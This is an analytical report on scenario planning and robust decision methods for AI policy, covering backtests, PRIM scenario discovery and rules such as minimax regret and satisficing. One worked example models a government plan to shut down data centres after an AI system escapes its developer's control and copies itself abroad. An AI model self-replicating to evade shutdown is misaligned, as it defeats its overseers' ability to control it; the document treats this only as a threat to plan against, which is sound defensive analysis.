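The world of 2026 also combined very capable AI with wide use and easy access, which none of the five scenarios in the first set did. Two of them had the highest capability score. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, many people use AI but few organisations can get the best models, while in Unpredictable Advanced AI the models are widely available but little used. In reality, use and access grew together. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, and China became the leader in models that anyone can download. A department that tested a policy against all five scenarios would not have tested it against this combination.

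The dimensions lasted better than the stories. When GO-Science reviewed its five uncertainties for the 2026 edition, it judged that they still covered the main questions. It changed them only slightly, though it rewrote all the supporting evidence. This suggests that a government can reuse a scenario space for several years if it updates the values and the stories.

Events soon tested the June 2026 set too. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that one of the company's unreleased models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind the proof-checking software Lean verified the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge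 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

Two of the five scenarios in the June set, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, assume that progress slows and that AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. The mathematical results do not directly contradict this. Mathematics is unusually suitable for AI because computers can check proofs, and most cognitive work cannot be checked this way. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A model could therefore solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still do worse than a person at most office tasks.

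The assumption that progress slows looks less plausible. METR's estimate points to acceleration, at least at one leading company, so a slow path to 2030 would now require a sharp slowdown within the next few years. A chip shortage or an international agreement to pause might cause one. These would leave governments in very different positions, since only an agreement would come with inspectors. Officials should keep a slow scenario but rewrite its opening to say what slowed AI down. They should not give the slow path extra weight merely because it has two storylines and Take-Off has one.

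### A computer's scenarios for six countries

A backtest gives a method only the information available on some past date and then compares its output with what followed. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) reports a backtest of a program that writes scenarios about wars. An analyst first lists the events that could happen, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The program then searches for chains of events that obey a set of rules, such as that a country must have a motive for its actions. It returns one story for each different outcome it can reach.

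The test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs. An outcome was a list of the pairs at war, so there were 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable outcomes. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events per story, the program found eight outcomes. Five pairs were at war in at least one of them: Russia–Ukraine, Russia–US, Iran–Israel, Iran–US and Iran–Ukraine.

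Three of those pairs fought before January 2026. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024 and 2025, and the United States and Iran did so in June 2025. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace went to war.

The program probably added something to its starting data, but much less than a comparison with chance suggests. Five pairs picked at random from all 15 would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the starting data, news reports from the last week of 2020, marked just seven pairs as tense or hostile, and all three wars were among them. Five pairs picked at random from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time.

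Abdelwahed and colleagues also knew the outcomes when they wrote in 2026, after all three wars, and they chose the countries, possible events and rules themselves. They used weeks in 2020 to set the thresholds for reading the news, which limits one source of hindsight, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test. They also defined war more loosely in the results than in the starting data. A pair of countries counted as at war on the starting date only if each side had used force against the other at least 280 times in one week of news reports, but afterwards two days of strikes were enough.

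None of the program's stories combined the war in Ukraine with another war, although Russia and Ukraine were still fighting when Iran fought Israel and the United States. Raising the limit to seven events added a story with both the Ukraine war and the US–Iran war, but required more computing. The program's sequence of events leading to the invasion of Ukraine was also odd. Russia does mass troops before attacking, but only after Ukraine has asked Iran for help and threatened Russia.

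### Right for the wrong reasons

A set of scenarios can include the actual outcome and still be of little use. A list of all 32,768 possible outcomes would have been certain to include it, but would not have helped anyone prepare. Including the actual outcome is more impressive when the set covers a smaller share of possible futures.

The cause a scenario gives also matters, because countermeasures often act on causes. Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the same program on shipping routes. For the Panama Canal, it correctly included a future in which shipping lines divert their cargo. In that scenario an accident blocks the canal until the authorities clear it, but the real cause was a drought that began in 2023. A company that had read the scenario might have paid for faster salvage, which would not have helped with low water. The scenario also had the ships going around South America, whereas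 the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail, an option the analysts had not listed.

A scenario that gets the cause of a crisis wrong can still prepare people well if the response is the same. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that Shell's scenarios before 1973 concerned oil producers' revenues and supply, not war. The embargo followed a war, but managers who had planned for scarce and expensive oil could use much of that plan. *AI 2027* may prove useful in the same way. A company that improved its security in 2025 because of the theft in the story would be safer against criminals and AI agents, even if China never tried to steal anything. Britain's influenza plans did not help in this way because the response they set out did not suit COVID-19.

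### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Even a set of scenarios that matches events well is useful only if it helps people think better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which people considered many detailed futures for Canada and Japan. They raised their estimates for so many of these futures that the probabilities of mutually exclusive ones added up to more than 100%. The effect was greatest among flexible thinkers, who otherwise tended to forecast best, possibly because they found it easier to believe each story.

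In experiments published in 1993, the business strategy researcher Paul Schoemaker found that working with scenarios tended to widen the ranges business students gave for uncertain quantities. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so widening them often helps, although a range can become too wide to guide a decision.

The two results are compatible because a vivid story makes an unusual future seem more likely, which helps people who had ignored it but misleads people who had already given it enough weight. Forcing the probabilities to add up to 1 only partly solves the problem. In the invented example, S6 had a probability of 0.15. If a story about it leads a planner to raise that to 0.30 while the other five stay the same, the total is 1.15, and scaling everything down still leaves S6 at 0.26. Planners can guard against this by writing down their probabilities before they read the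 stories and asking what new evidence justifies each change.

Neither experiment tested whether organisations make better decisions, which is much harder to measure. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision is mixed. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used and regularly ask for its scenarios, but this shows demand, not that any policy improved.

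### When a scenario changes what happens

People who read a scenario may act on it and so make it more or less likely. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had an early effect of this kind, since OpenAI hired him a year after he published it. *AI 2027* reached a far larger audience, and Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped it would both predict the most likely future and start a conversation about how to steer towards a better one. If it persuaded governments to slow AI down, its dates would turn out too early. But officials who read about China stealing an American model might instead decide that a race is inevitable and speed up AI development, which would make the scenario's race ending more likely.

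Scenarios are hard to grade because a warning that people heeded can look like a false alarm. One solution is to state what the forecast assumes. GO-Science's scenarios assume no new British policies, so a policy that averted one of them would not prove it wrong. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as the technology allowed, so a deliberate pause would not count against its forecast. But if a pause comes, nobody will be able to observe the faster path to check the forecast.

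## Testing a countermeasure against thousands of futures

A scenario can expose a weakness in a plan even if it never comes true. In Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, analysts use a computer to search hundreds or thousands of possible futures for the ones in which a plan fails, then revise the plan and search again. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis backwards, because it starts from the plan.

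### How the loop works

The method has four steps:

1. Analysts and decision-makers list the uncertainties, the available actions, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them.
2. A computer model runs each candidate plan through many combinations of assumptions and records the results.
3. Statistical software looks for what the failures have in common.
4. The decision-makers weigh the plan's weaknesses against the cost of fixing them. They either accept the plan or revise it and start again.

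Suppose a government wants to be able to shut down data centres quickly if an AI system escapes its developer's control. The four lists might begin like this:

| List | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | days of warning, share of the system's computers that are abroad |
| Actions | emergency legal powers, staff on call, agreements with other countries |
| Relationships | how fast the system copies itself, how fast officials can find and disconnect the copies |
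| Measures | copies still running after a month, economic cost of the shutdown |

Each run of the model uses one value for each uncertainty. Analysts often choose the values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many equal slices as there are runs and draws one value from each slice. If the warning time could be anything from 0 to 50 days, 100 of 1,000 runs will have less than five days of warning.

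The share of runs in which a plan fails depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail. If the shutdown plan fails whenever officials have less than ten days' warning, it fails in 20% of the runs. If the analysts had set the range of warning times at 0 to 100 days, it would fail in only 10%, although the plan and the world would be the same.

### Finding what the failures have in common

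A list of 200 failures is hard to act on. Bryant and Lempert set out a method called scenario discovery in a 2010 article. It replaces the list with a short description, such as "less than ten days' warning and more than 30% of the computers abroad". These conditions define a box in the space of futures.

The usual way to find the box is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, report that it is still the predominant algorithm for this purpose. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, explain its steps:

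1. Start with a box that contains every future.
2. List the slices that could come off it. For a number, such as days of warning, these are a thin slice of the lowest values and a thin slice of the highest. For a category, such as rivalry between states, the slice is every future in that category.
3. Remove the slice that most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures.
4. Repeat, and keep a record of every box along the way.

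The analyst then chooses a box from the record, mainly by comparing two figures:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

Suppose the shutdown plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a box of 150 futures contains 120 of the failures. Its coverage is 120 ÷ 200 = 60%, and its density is 120 ÷ 150 = 80%. Outside the box, the plan fails in 80 of 850 futures, or 9%. The conditions that define the box matter, but they don't explain the other 80 failures.

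More trimming usually raises density and lowers coverage. A smaller box might contain 70 futures, 67 of them failures, giving 96% density but only 34% coverage. For catastrophic risk, it makes sense to favour coverage, since a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm. Analysts also prefer boxes with few conditions, which are easier to explain and plan for.

Bryant and Lempert tested the method on a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine factors over 882 runs and looked for the conditions that made the policy too expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for such studies, repeats the analysis with their data. The policy failed by costing too much in 89 runs. The PRIM algorithm narrowed the ranges of the factors until it reached a set of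 six conditions that only failed runs met, but this set covered only half of the failures. An earlier set, with four conditions, covered 75% of the failures (its coverage), and 77% of the runs that met it were failures (its density).

A test could not rule out that one of those four conditions, the fuel's production cost, had been included by chance. Without it, coverage was 76% and density was 72%. So the policy was most likely to be too expensive when biomass was scarce, fallback supplies were costly and drivers cut back little as prices rose. PRIM found no usable second box for the other 21 failures, so nearly a quarter of all the failures still had no short explanation.

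A box can also show that several conditions do harm only in combination. RAND tested a Californian water agency's long-term plan in 200 cases, and in 120 of them the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Lempert, Popper and colleagues report that costs were high only if three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least a tenth, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut imported water more than expected. The agency revised its plan, which reduced the number of high-cost cases to 25.

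PRIM has weaknesses that matter for AI. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists its tendency to fit chance patterns and to settle for a box that is only better than similar boxes. PRIM can also have trouble with categorical uncertainties, and many of the uncertainties about AI are categorical. Removing a category takes out many futures at once, so the simplest version of PRIM tends to remove categories even when that discards many failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend scoring each cut by the improvement per future removed, which did as well or better in all three of their test cases.

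Boxes also fit diagonal boundaries badly. If the shutdown plan fails whenever an AI system copies itself faster than officials can disconnect the copies, failure depends on the difference between the two speeds, and no limit on either speed alone describes the failures well. Analysts can rotate the axes before they run PRIM, but the resulting conditions are harder to explain. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that makes slanted cuts and found that it did no better than the established methods.

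### A plan for the twenty-first century

In their 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues went through the loop several times to look for policies that the world could adopt at the time to have both strong economic growth and a healthy environment over the following hundred years. They used a simple model called Wonderland, which covers the economy, population and environment of a rich North and a poorer South, and adapted it to have 43 inputs. They chose it because more detailed models could not produce a wide enough range of futures.

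In Wonderland, the environment can absorb pollution up to a threshold that nobody can see until the world crosses it. The outcome depends heavily on whether the economy grows faster than the "decoupling rate", the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output. The first plans added a fixed amount to this rate.

Lempert and colleagues scored each future in four ways, because people disagree about what a good future is. Two scores counted income and life expectancy, one for the North alone and one for the whole world, and the other two also counted the environment. The team then calculated each plan's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available plan. A regret of one percentage point is roughly the difference between the twentieth century as a whole and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

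| Plan | What it does | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the Course | nothing new | growth outpaces decoupling |
| Slight Speed-Up | adds 1 point to the decoupling rate in both regions | growth outpaces decoupling by more than a little |
| Crash Effort | adds 2 points in the North and 4 in the South | the problem would largely have solved itself |
| No Increase | makes decoupling keep up with growth, whatever the cost | cleaner growth is very expensive in the South |
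| Safety Valve | has the same goal, but limits the yearly cost to 1% of output | 51 of 2,278 futures |

The team tried 16 plans that added fixed amounts, including the first three in the table. Each failed badly on at least one of the four scores in a wide range of futures.

Planners who test a policy on only a few representative scenarios can miss serious failures. Slight Speed-Up, for example, did well on all four scores in the team's versions of three well-known scenarios by the Global Scenario Group, including "Barbarization", in which environmental and social stress overwhelms institutions. But the plan failed catastrophically in a version of Barbarization with slightly different assumptions about growth and decoupling.

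No Increase looked robust at first, so the team used a computer to search for the future where it performed worst, starting from 500 random points. In that future, pollution was a minor threat, but cleaner growth in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. Enforcing the plan's target anyway wrecked the South's economy, for a regret of 13 points, so the team added the cost limit that defines Safety Valve.

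To test Safety Valve, the team sampled 5,000 futures and kept the 2,278 with plausible population figures. The plan had a regret above two points in 51 of them. The best alternative in those 51 futures was a plan called M12, which sets looser targets but enforces them at any cost. The team then calculated how likely the 51 futures would have to be before M12 became the better choice:

expected regret = (2,227 × A + φ × 51 × B) ÷ (2,227 + φ × 51)

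Here A is a plan's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve works, and B is its average regret in the 51 where Safety Valve fails. φ is how many times more likely each of those 51 futures is than each of the other 2,227. M12 has lower expected regret than Safety Valve only if φ is nearly 10 or more. At φ = 10, the 51 futures have a combined probability of 510 ÷ 2,737, or about 19%. People who put that probability at 2% and people who put it at 15% can therefore both choose Safety Valve.

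The team also asked RAND experts for surprises that might defeat the plan. The experts suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and no longer cares about nature. None of these changed the result much. The technological leap had the largest reported effect, reducing the critical value of φ from nearly 10 to about 5. Lempert and colleagues think the experts would probably have found a surprise that broke the plan if they had had more time or the team had been willing to change the model further.

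They also stress that the study is a demonstration and does not support real policy recommendations. The experts stood in for the people the policies would affect, and the Wonderland model left out basics such as education. In Safety Valve's worst future, epidemics devastate the South, partly because the model's future leaders there give no weight to human health. A reader could reasonably dismiss that future as a product of the model.

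### What researchers have simulated for AI

By the end of 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that takes an AI policy through the whole loop. ter Horst and colleagues list uses of scenario discovery in health systems, climate adaptation, tourism and logistics, but none in AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and argues that it is valuable for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) presents a design for a laboratory that would simulate how companies and others respond to regulation. The simulations would include rules that undermine each other and companies that comply only for show.

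Researchers have built several small models of AI races, which vary a few assumptions at a time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that race because each wants to be first and each bears only part of the danger it creates. They get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. A common rule on how much they put into research would stretch that to 69 months.

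Gan ran the model assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and again assuming 25%. The contest to be first explained 65% of the extra risk from racing in the first case but 44% in the second, so which cause matters more depends on a probability that nobody knows. A full study would vary the other assumptions too, in thousands of combinations. Programming is no longer much of an obstacle, since Gan had Anthropic's Claude write the simulation code.

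*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) covers more combinations. It maps the choices of two rival states according to the gap between their AI abilities and the risk of catastrophe. The map has four regions, which differ in whether racing, pausing or both are stable. Their sizes depend on the winner's advantage and on how uncertain the technology is. Lempert and colleagues charted their plans in a similar way, across rates of growth and decoupling. But this map shows what states would choose, so a planner would still have to add countermeasures and see which ones move states towards a pause.

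Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to stress-test the influential models that forecast AI progress from computing power. These models would be a natural starting point for a full study because they already calculate outcomes from explicit assumptions, but they would need extra parts to represent what governments can do.

### What an untested model can show

No validated model estimates how an AI countermeasure would change the chance of a catastrophe. A water agency can check its model against decades of rainfall and demand, but no one has records of AI systems escaping human control under different licensing laws. Running a bad model 10,000 times does not correct its errors, and the large number of runs may make readers too confident in the results.

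Lempert, Popper and colleagues reply that the method uses models to work out the consequences of different assumptions, so a model can be useful without making accurate predictions. Their best example is a US law under which the federal government covers part of the insurance losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated its renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of model runs and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards.

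The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the law saved taxpayers money. RAND could show this without predicting how much Congress would pay, and Congress renewed the law. But working out who pays is mostly arithmetic once analysts have assumed an attack and a level of compensation, whereas the effect of a safety law on an AI system's behaviour is far less certain.

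Comparing different models can still expose hidden assumptions about AI. Suppose a government plans to slow the AI race by convincing its rival that advanced AI is dangerous. The plan could work in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where a state's best response is to pause once the risk passes a certain threshold. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the risk does not affect whether a state deploys its AI. This is probably because a catastrophe would harm everyone regardless of who caused it, so a state that holds back gains little safety if its rival goes ahead. Neither model has a record of successful predictions, but comparing them shows that the plan relies on a state being able to make itself safer by pausing. The government could look for ways to make that true, such as an agreement with inspections.

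The reply therefore works when the aim is to find weaknesses, because one believable failure is enough to show that a plan depends on something its planners had not noticed. Somebody still has to judge whether the failure is believable, as with the indifferent leaders in Safety Valve's worst future.

Testing a plan against thousands of futures does not show that it is safe. The plan could succeed in every run and still fail against a danger that the modellers left out, and several models can leave out the same danger. For example, all three race models cover competition between companies or states but not deliberate misuse.

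The method is probably most useful for the parts of a plan that people can test. In the shutdown example, officials could hold drills to measure how long it takes to contact a data centre's operator, obtain a legal order and disconnect the machines. With those measurements, analysts could model fairly reliably which delays matter most. Nobody can measure in advance how fast an escaped AI system would spread, so analysts would have to vary that speed widely and report the speed at which the plan stops working.

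## Rules for choosing when probabilities are not agreed

One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated plan but disagree about how to choose among the remaining plans.

Suppose a government can pay for only one of three safety programmes. Its advisers designed programme X for S5, the most likely of the six scenarios, and programme Y for S6, the worst. Programme Z is a broad mix of measures. Columns X, Y and Z give invented figures for the chance of catastrophe under each programme, in percent. A programme's regret in a scenario is its chance of catastrophe minus the lowest chance among the three programmes, in percentage points.

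| Scenario | Probability | X | Y | Z | Regret of X | Regret of Y | Regret of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: slow, hold, cooperation | 0.10 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| S2: slow, hold, rivalry | 0.15 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| S3: slow, fail, cooperation | 0.10 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| S4: slow, fail, rivalry | 0.20 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| S5: fast, hold, rivalry | 0.30 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 16 | 7 |
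| S6: fast, fail, rivalry | 0.15 | 35 | 20 | 33 | 15 | 0 | 13 |

No programme dominates another, so the government needs a rule.

### Five rules

In the formulas below, L(a, s) is the chance of catastrophe if the government adopts programme a and scenario s occurs. A government that trusts its probabilities can choose the programme with the least expected loss:

expected loss of a = p₁ × L(a, s₁) + p₂ × L(a, s₂) + … + pₙ × L(a, sₙ)

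This is predict-then-act with losses in place of gains. The expected loss is 9.95 for X, 12.55 for Z and 15.3 for Y, so X ranks first.

A government that doesn't trust any probabilities can compare the programmes by their worst results, a rule that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950:

worst-case loss of a = the largest L(a, s) in any scenario

All three programmes do worst in S6, where the chance of catastrophe is 35% under X, 33% under Z and 20% under Y. Y is therefore the best choice when programmes are compared by their worst case, and it would still be the best if X and Z removed the risk completely in the other five scenarios.

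Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed in 1951 to compare options by their regret:

regret of a in s = L(a, s) − the smallest L(b, s) for any programme b

The government then chooses the programme whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 15 for X, 16 for Y and 13 for Z, so it chooses Z. *Coping with Inductive Risk* notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with Wald's, although the two give the same choice only in special cases. They would do so, for example, if the best programme for each scenario left the same chance of catastrophe in all six, because calculating regret would then subtract the same number from every figure and leave the order unchanged.

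Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, starts from a standard c that the government considers good enough:

score of a = the number of scenarios in which L(a, s) ≤ c

If the standard is a chance of catastrophe of at most 10%, Z meets it in five of the six scenarios, X in three and Y in none. If the standard is at most 20%, Y meets it in all six, and X and Z each meet it in five.

Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, combines a standard with a best estimate. It measures how wrong the estimate can be before an option misses the standard:

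robustness of a = the largest h for which a meets the standard at every value within h of the best estimate

Suppose the probability of S6 is uncertain, with a best guess of 15%, and the other five probabilities shrink or grow in proportion as it changes. If the standard is an expected loss of at most 18%, Z meets it until the probability of S6 reaches 38%, X until 42% and Y until 64%. Measured from the best guess, their robustness is 23, 27 and 49 percentage points, so Y is the most robust. If the government tightens the standard to 13%, Y misses it even if the best guess is right. X is then the most robust, with 10 points against 2 for Z.

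### How likely the worst case has to be

X wins on expected loss because S6 has a probability of only 15%. If q is the probability of S6 and the others keep their proportions, the expected losses are:

X: 5.53 × (1 − q) + 35 × q

Y: 14.47 × (1 − q) + 20 × q

Z: 8.94 × (1 − q) + 33 × q

Y overtakes X once q reaches about 37%. Z does not come first at any value of q, because Y passes it at 30% and it does not catch up with X until 63%. Z is the best programme in S3 and S4, where progress is slow and alignment methods fail, but it would come first overall only if the combined probability of those two scenarios rose from 30% to about 67%.

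As with Safety Valve, officials with estimates as different as 5% and 30% for S6 can agree on X if they accept the rest of the table.

The break-even point is 37% because X is 15 points worse than Y if S6 occurs and about 9 points better on average if it does not. When the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, even a small chance of that loss can make the cautious option better.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a case of this kind. They compared maximising expected utility with the precautionary principle and with three robust approaches, for a village with much the same problem as Eker and Kwakkel's lakeside town. Development brings income but adds phosphorus to the water, and above some unknown concentration the lake suddenly turns cloudy, sometimes for good. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from a university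 course, rebuilds part of the study. Below the threshold, the average concentration follows this rule:

next year's concentration = 0.2 × this year's + 0.1 + the pollution the village allows

The 0.1 is natural inflow. Above the threshold, the lake recycles another 0.25 a year, which makes recovery harder. A cloudy lake lowers the village's utility by 10 units a year, while each unit of pollution raises it by 1.

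Evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, with a best estimate of about 0.8. If the village fully trusts that estimate, its best plan is Strategy A, which starts with pollution of 0.31 a year and raises it gradually. But the starting amount alone pushes the concentration towards (0.1 + 0.31) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.51. If the threshold is 0.3, the lake turns cloudy before the village learns where it is. A cautious alternative, Strategy G, starts at 0.01 a year and keeps about twice the safety margin.

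The course simulated both strategies over 100 years, with future utility discounted at 3% a year:

| True threshold | Utility of A | Utility of G | Regret from choosing the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.24 | 7.27 | 7.98 |
| 0.3 | −310.81 | −17.38 | 293.43 |

One of Lempert and Collins's robust criteria weights the two kinds of regret by z, the village's confidence in its best estimate:

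weighted regret = z × (regret if the estimate is right) + (1 − z) × (regret in the worst case)

With the course's numbers, A has the lower weighted regret only if z is above 97%. These figures are rough because the instructor could not fully reproduce the original results, read Strategy G's settings off a chart, and used a threshold of 0.9 to represent the case where the estimate is right. But A's possible loss is about 37 times its possible gain, so moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

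Lempert and Collins also tried satisficing, counting a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. In the course's version, A fails that test whenever the threshold is below 0.6, while G passes at every threshold tried.

Studies of climate policy have found similar results. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, found that criteria giving extra weight to the worst cases favour more emissions cuts early on.

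### Why the rules disagree

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains the disagreements by breaking each rule into three steps. An analyst first decides whether to use the raw results, convert them into regrets or mark them as pass or fail. The analyst then selects all the scenarios or only some, such as the worst, and combines their results into one number, for example by averaging. Wald's rule uses raw results from one scenario, Savage's uses regrets from one scenario, and satisficing uses passes and fails from all scenarios.

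McPhail and colleagues tested ten measures on three planning problems. They had 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply and 125 scenarios, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy and 28 scenarios, and 11 flood plans for an invented Dutch river, the Waas, and 3,000 scenarios. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked them the same way. The table shows how often some of the measures agreed:

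| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and plain average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and plain average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

The worst-case rule did badly in Adelaide because many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, so it ranked them as equal. This could easily happen with AI. If the government added a scenario in which catastrophe was certain whichever programme it chose, X, Y and Z would all have a worst case of 100%, and the rule could not separate them. All three would have zero regret in that scenario, so adding it would not affect Savage's rule, which would still choose Z.

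Whether measures agreed depended most on how they combined results. Measures based on the shape of the distribution often disagreed with the rest, and one pair agreed on only 8% of the Adelaide comparisons. Two regret measures usually agree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranked climate policies by largest regret and by average regret, and both favoured stringent cuts. The results were similar up to 2050 but then differed over when the world should start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. According to the study, satisficing might change the rankings more. McPhail and colleagues' comparison has no figures for satisficing, so it cannot show whether this is true.

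They also suggest matching the rule to the problem. Satisficing suits a hard requirement, such as a city's need for enough water. A regret rule suits planners who worry about paying for infrastructure that nobody needs. The more severe a failure would be, the more weight the extreme scenarios should get. An AI catastrophe is about as severe as a failure can be, which favours Y. But a government may worry about the 16 points of extra risk that Y would bring in S5, the most likely scenario.

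### The philosophical case for satisficing

Researchers behind Robust Decision Making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that does acceptably across the widest range of possibilities. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether this is a sound principle for long-term policy, including policy on AI and other threats to human survival.

Mogensen and Thorstad first consider making a best guess at the probabilities and maximising expected value, which the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. But a policy that is best on one guess may be catastrophic on others that the evidence does not rule out. They therefore picture a committee in which each member holds one of the sets of probabilities that fit the evidence. Some rules let a single member decide. If planners choose the option with the best worst-case expected value, only extreme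 members matter, even when most of the committee disagrees. If planners allow any option that at least one member ranks first, nearly everything may be allowed.

Counting votes seems more reasonable, and Mogensen and Thorstad compare two ways to do it. Under Starr's domain criterion, from the 1960s, each member votes for the option it ranks first, as in most national elections. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, where members vote for every option they find acceptable.

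First-choice voting can reject a policy that most members prefer if similar versions of it split the vote. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers a carbon tax combined with subsidies, and 40% prefers a tax alone. The combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of it with different subsidies, its supporters may split evenly, with 30% each, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this, since most members who accept one version would also accept the other.

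The same thing can happen to the three programmes if each scenario has one vote. X is best in three scenarios, Z in two and Y in one. If the government lists three versions of X, each slightly better than the others in one of S1, S2 and S5, each version gets one vote and Z wins with two. With a fixed standard of 5%, all three versions of X would pass in three scenarios and Z in none, so listing more versions would not change the result. Splitting is a danger in policy work because planners can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

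Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the standard for acceptable performance should be a fixed level. Lempert and colleagues usually define acceptable performance as low regret, partly so that decisions do not look foolish afterwards. But an option's regret depends on which other options are considered. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that firms competing for funding could exploit this by proposing projects that change how other projects rank.

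Suppose an agency that favours Y proposes a programme W, with a 15% chance of catastrophe in S6 and 30% in every other scenario. Nobody would choose W, but it is the best programme in S6, so adding it raises the largest regret from 15 to 20 for X and from 13 to 18 for Z. Y's stays at 16, so Y replaces Z as the winner. *Minimax decision rules* suggests measuring regret against the median option, which may make such manipulation harder. With only four programmes it does not help here, because adding W still changes the winner from Z to Y.

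Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that whether an outcome is a catastrophe does not depend on what the alternatives were. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if people discovered that it was already unavoidable, even though nobody would then have any regret in Savage's sense. Similarly, Y has zero regret in S6 but a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

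### Objections to counting scenarios

Counting votes requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Savage pointed out that anyone who gives weights to several probability estimates ends up with a single probability. If a planner gives equal weight to estimates of 10% and 30% for S6, their own probability is 20%. Robust satisficing would then rely on the precise probabilities that its supporters want to avoid.

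Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to Savage's argument, which depends on exactly one of the estimates being correct. If the evidence supports only a range, no estimate within it has to be the right one, and the weights are not probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is, partly because researchers in the field often describe the true probabilities as "unknown", as if there were a right answer.

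The reply fails when planners count scenarios, because exactly one scenario will occur. Counting the six scenarios equally is hard to distinguish from giving each a probability of one sixth. A programme that met the standard in S1, S3 and S6 would beat one that met it in S4 and S5, even though S4 and S5 have a combined probability of 50% and the other three have only 35%. Planners can weight the scenarios by probability instead, but only if they have probabilities they trust. With this weighting, Z meets the 10% standard with probability 0.85 and X with probability 0.55.

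The standard is open to challenge too, since the winner changes several times as it rises:

| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Programme that passes in the most scenarios |
|---|---|
| 2% to just under 9% | X |
| 9% to just under 12% | Z |
| 12% to just under 18% | X and Z tie |
| 18% to just under 20% | all three tie |
| 20% to just under 33% | Y |

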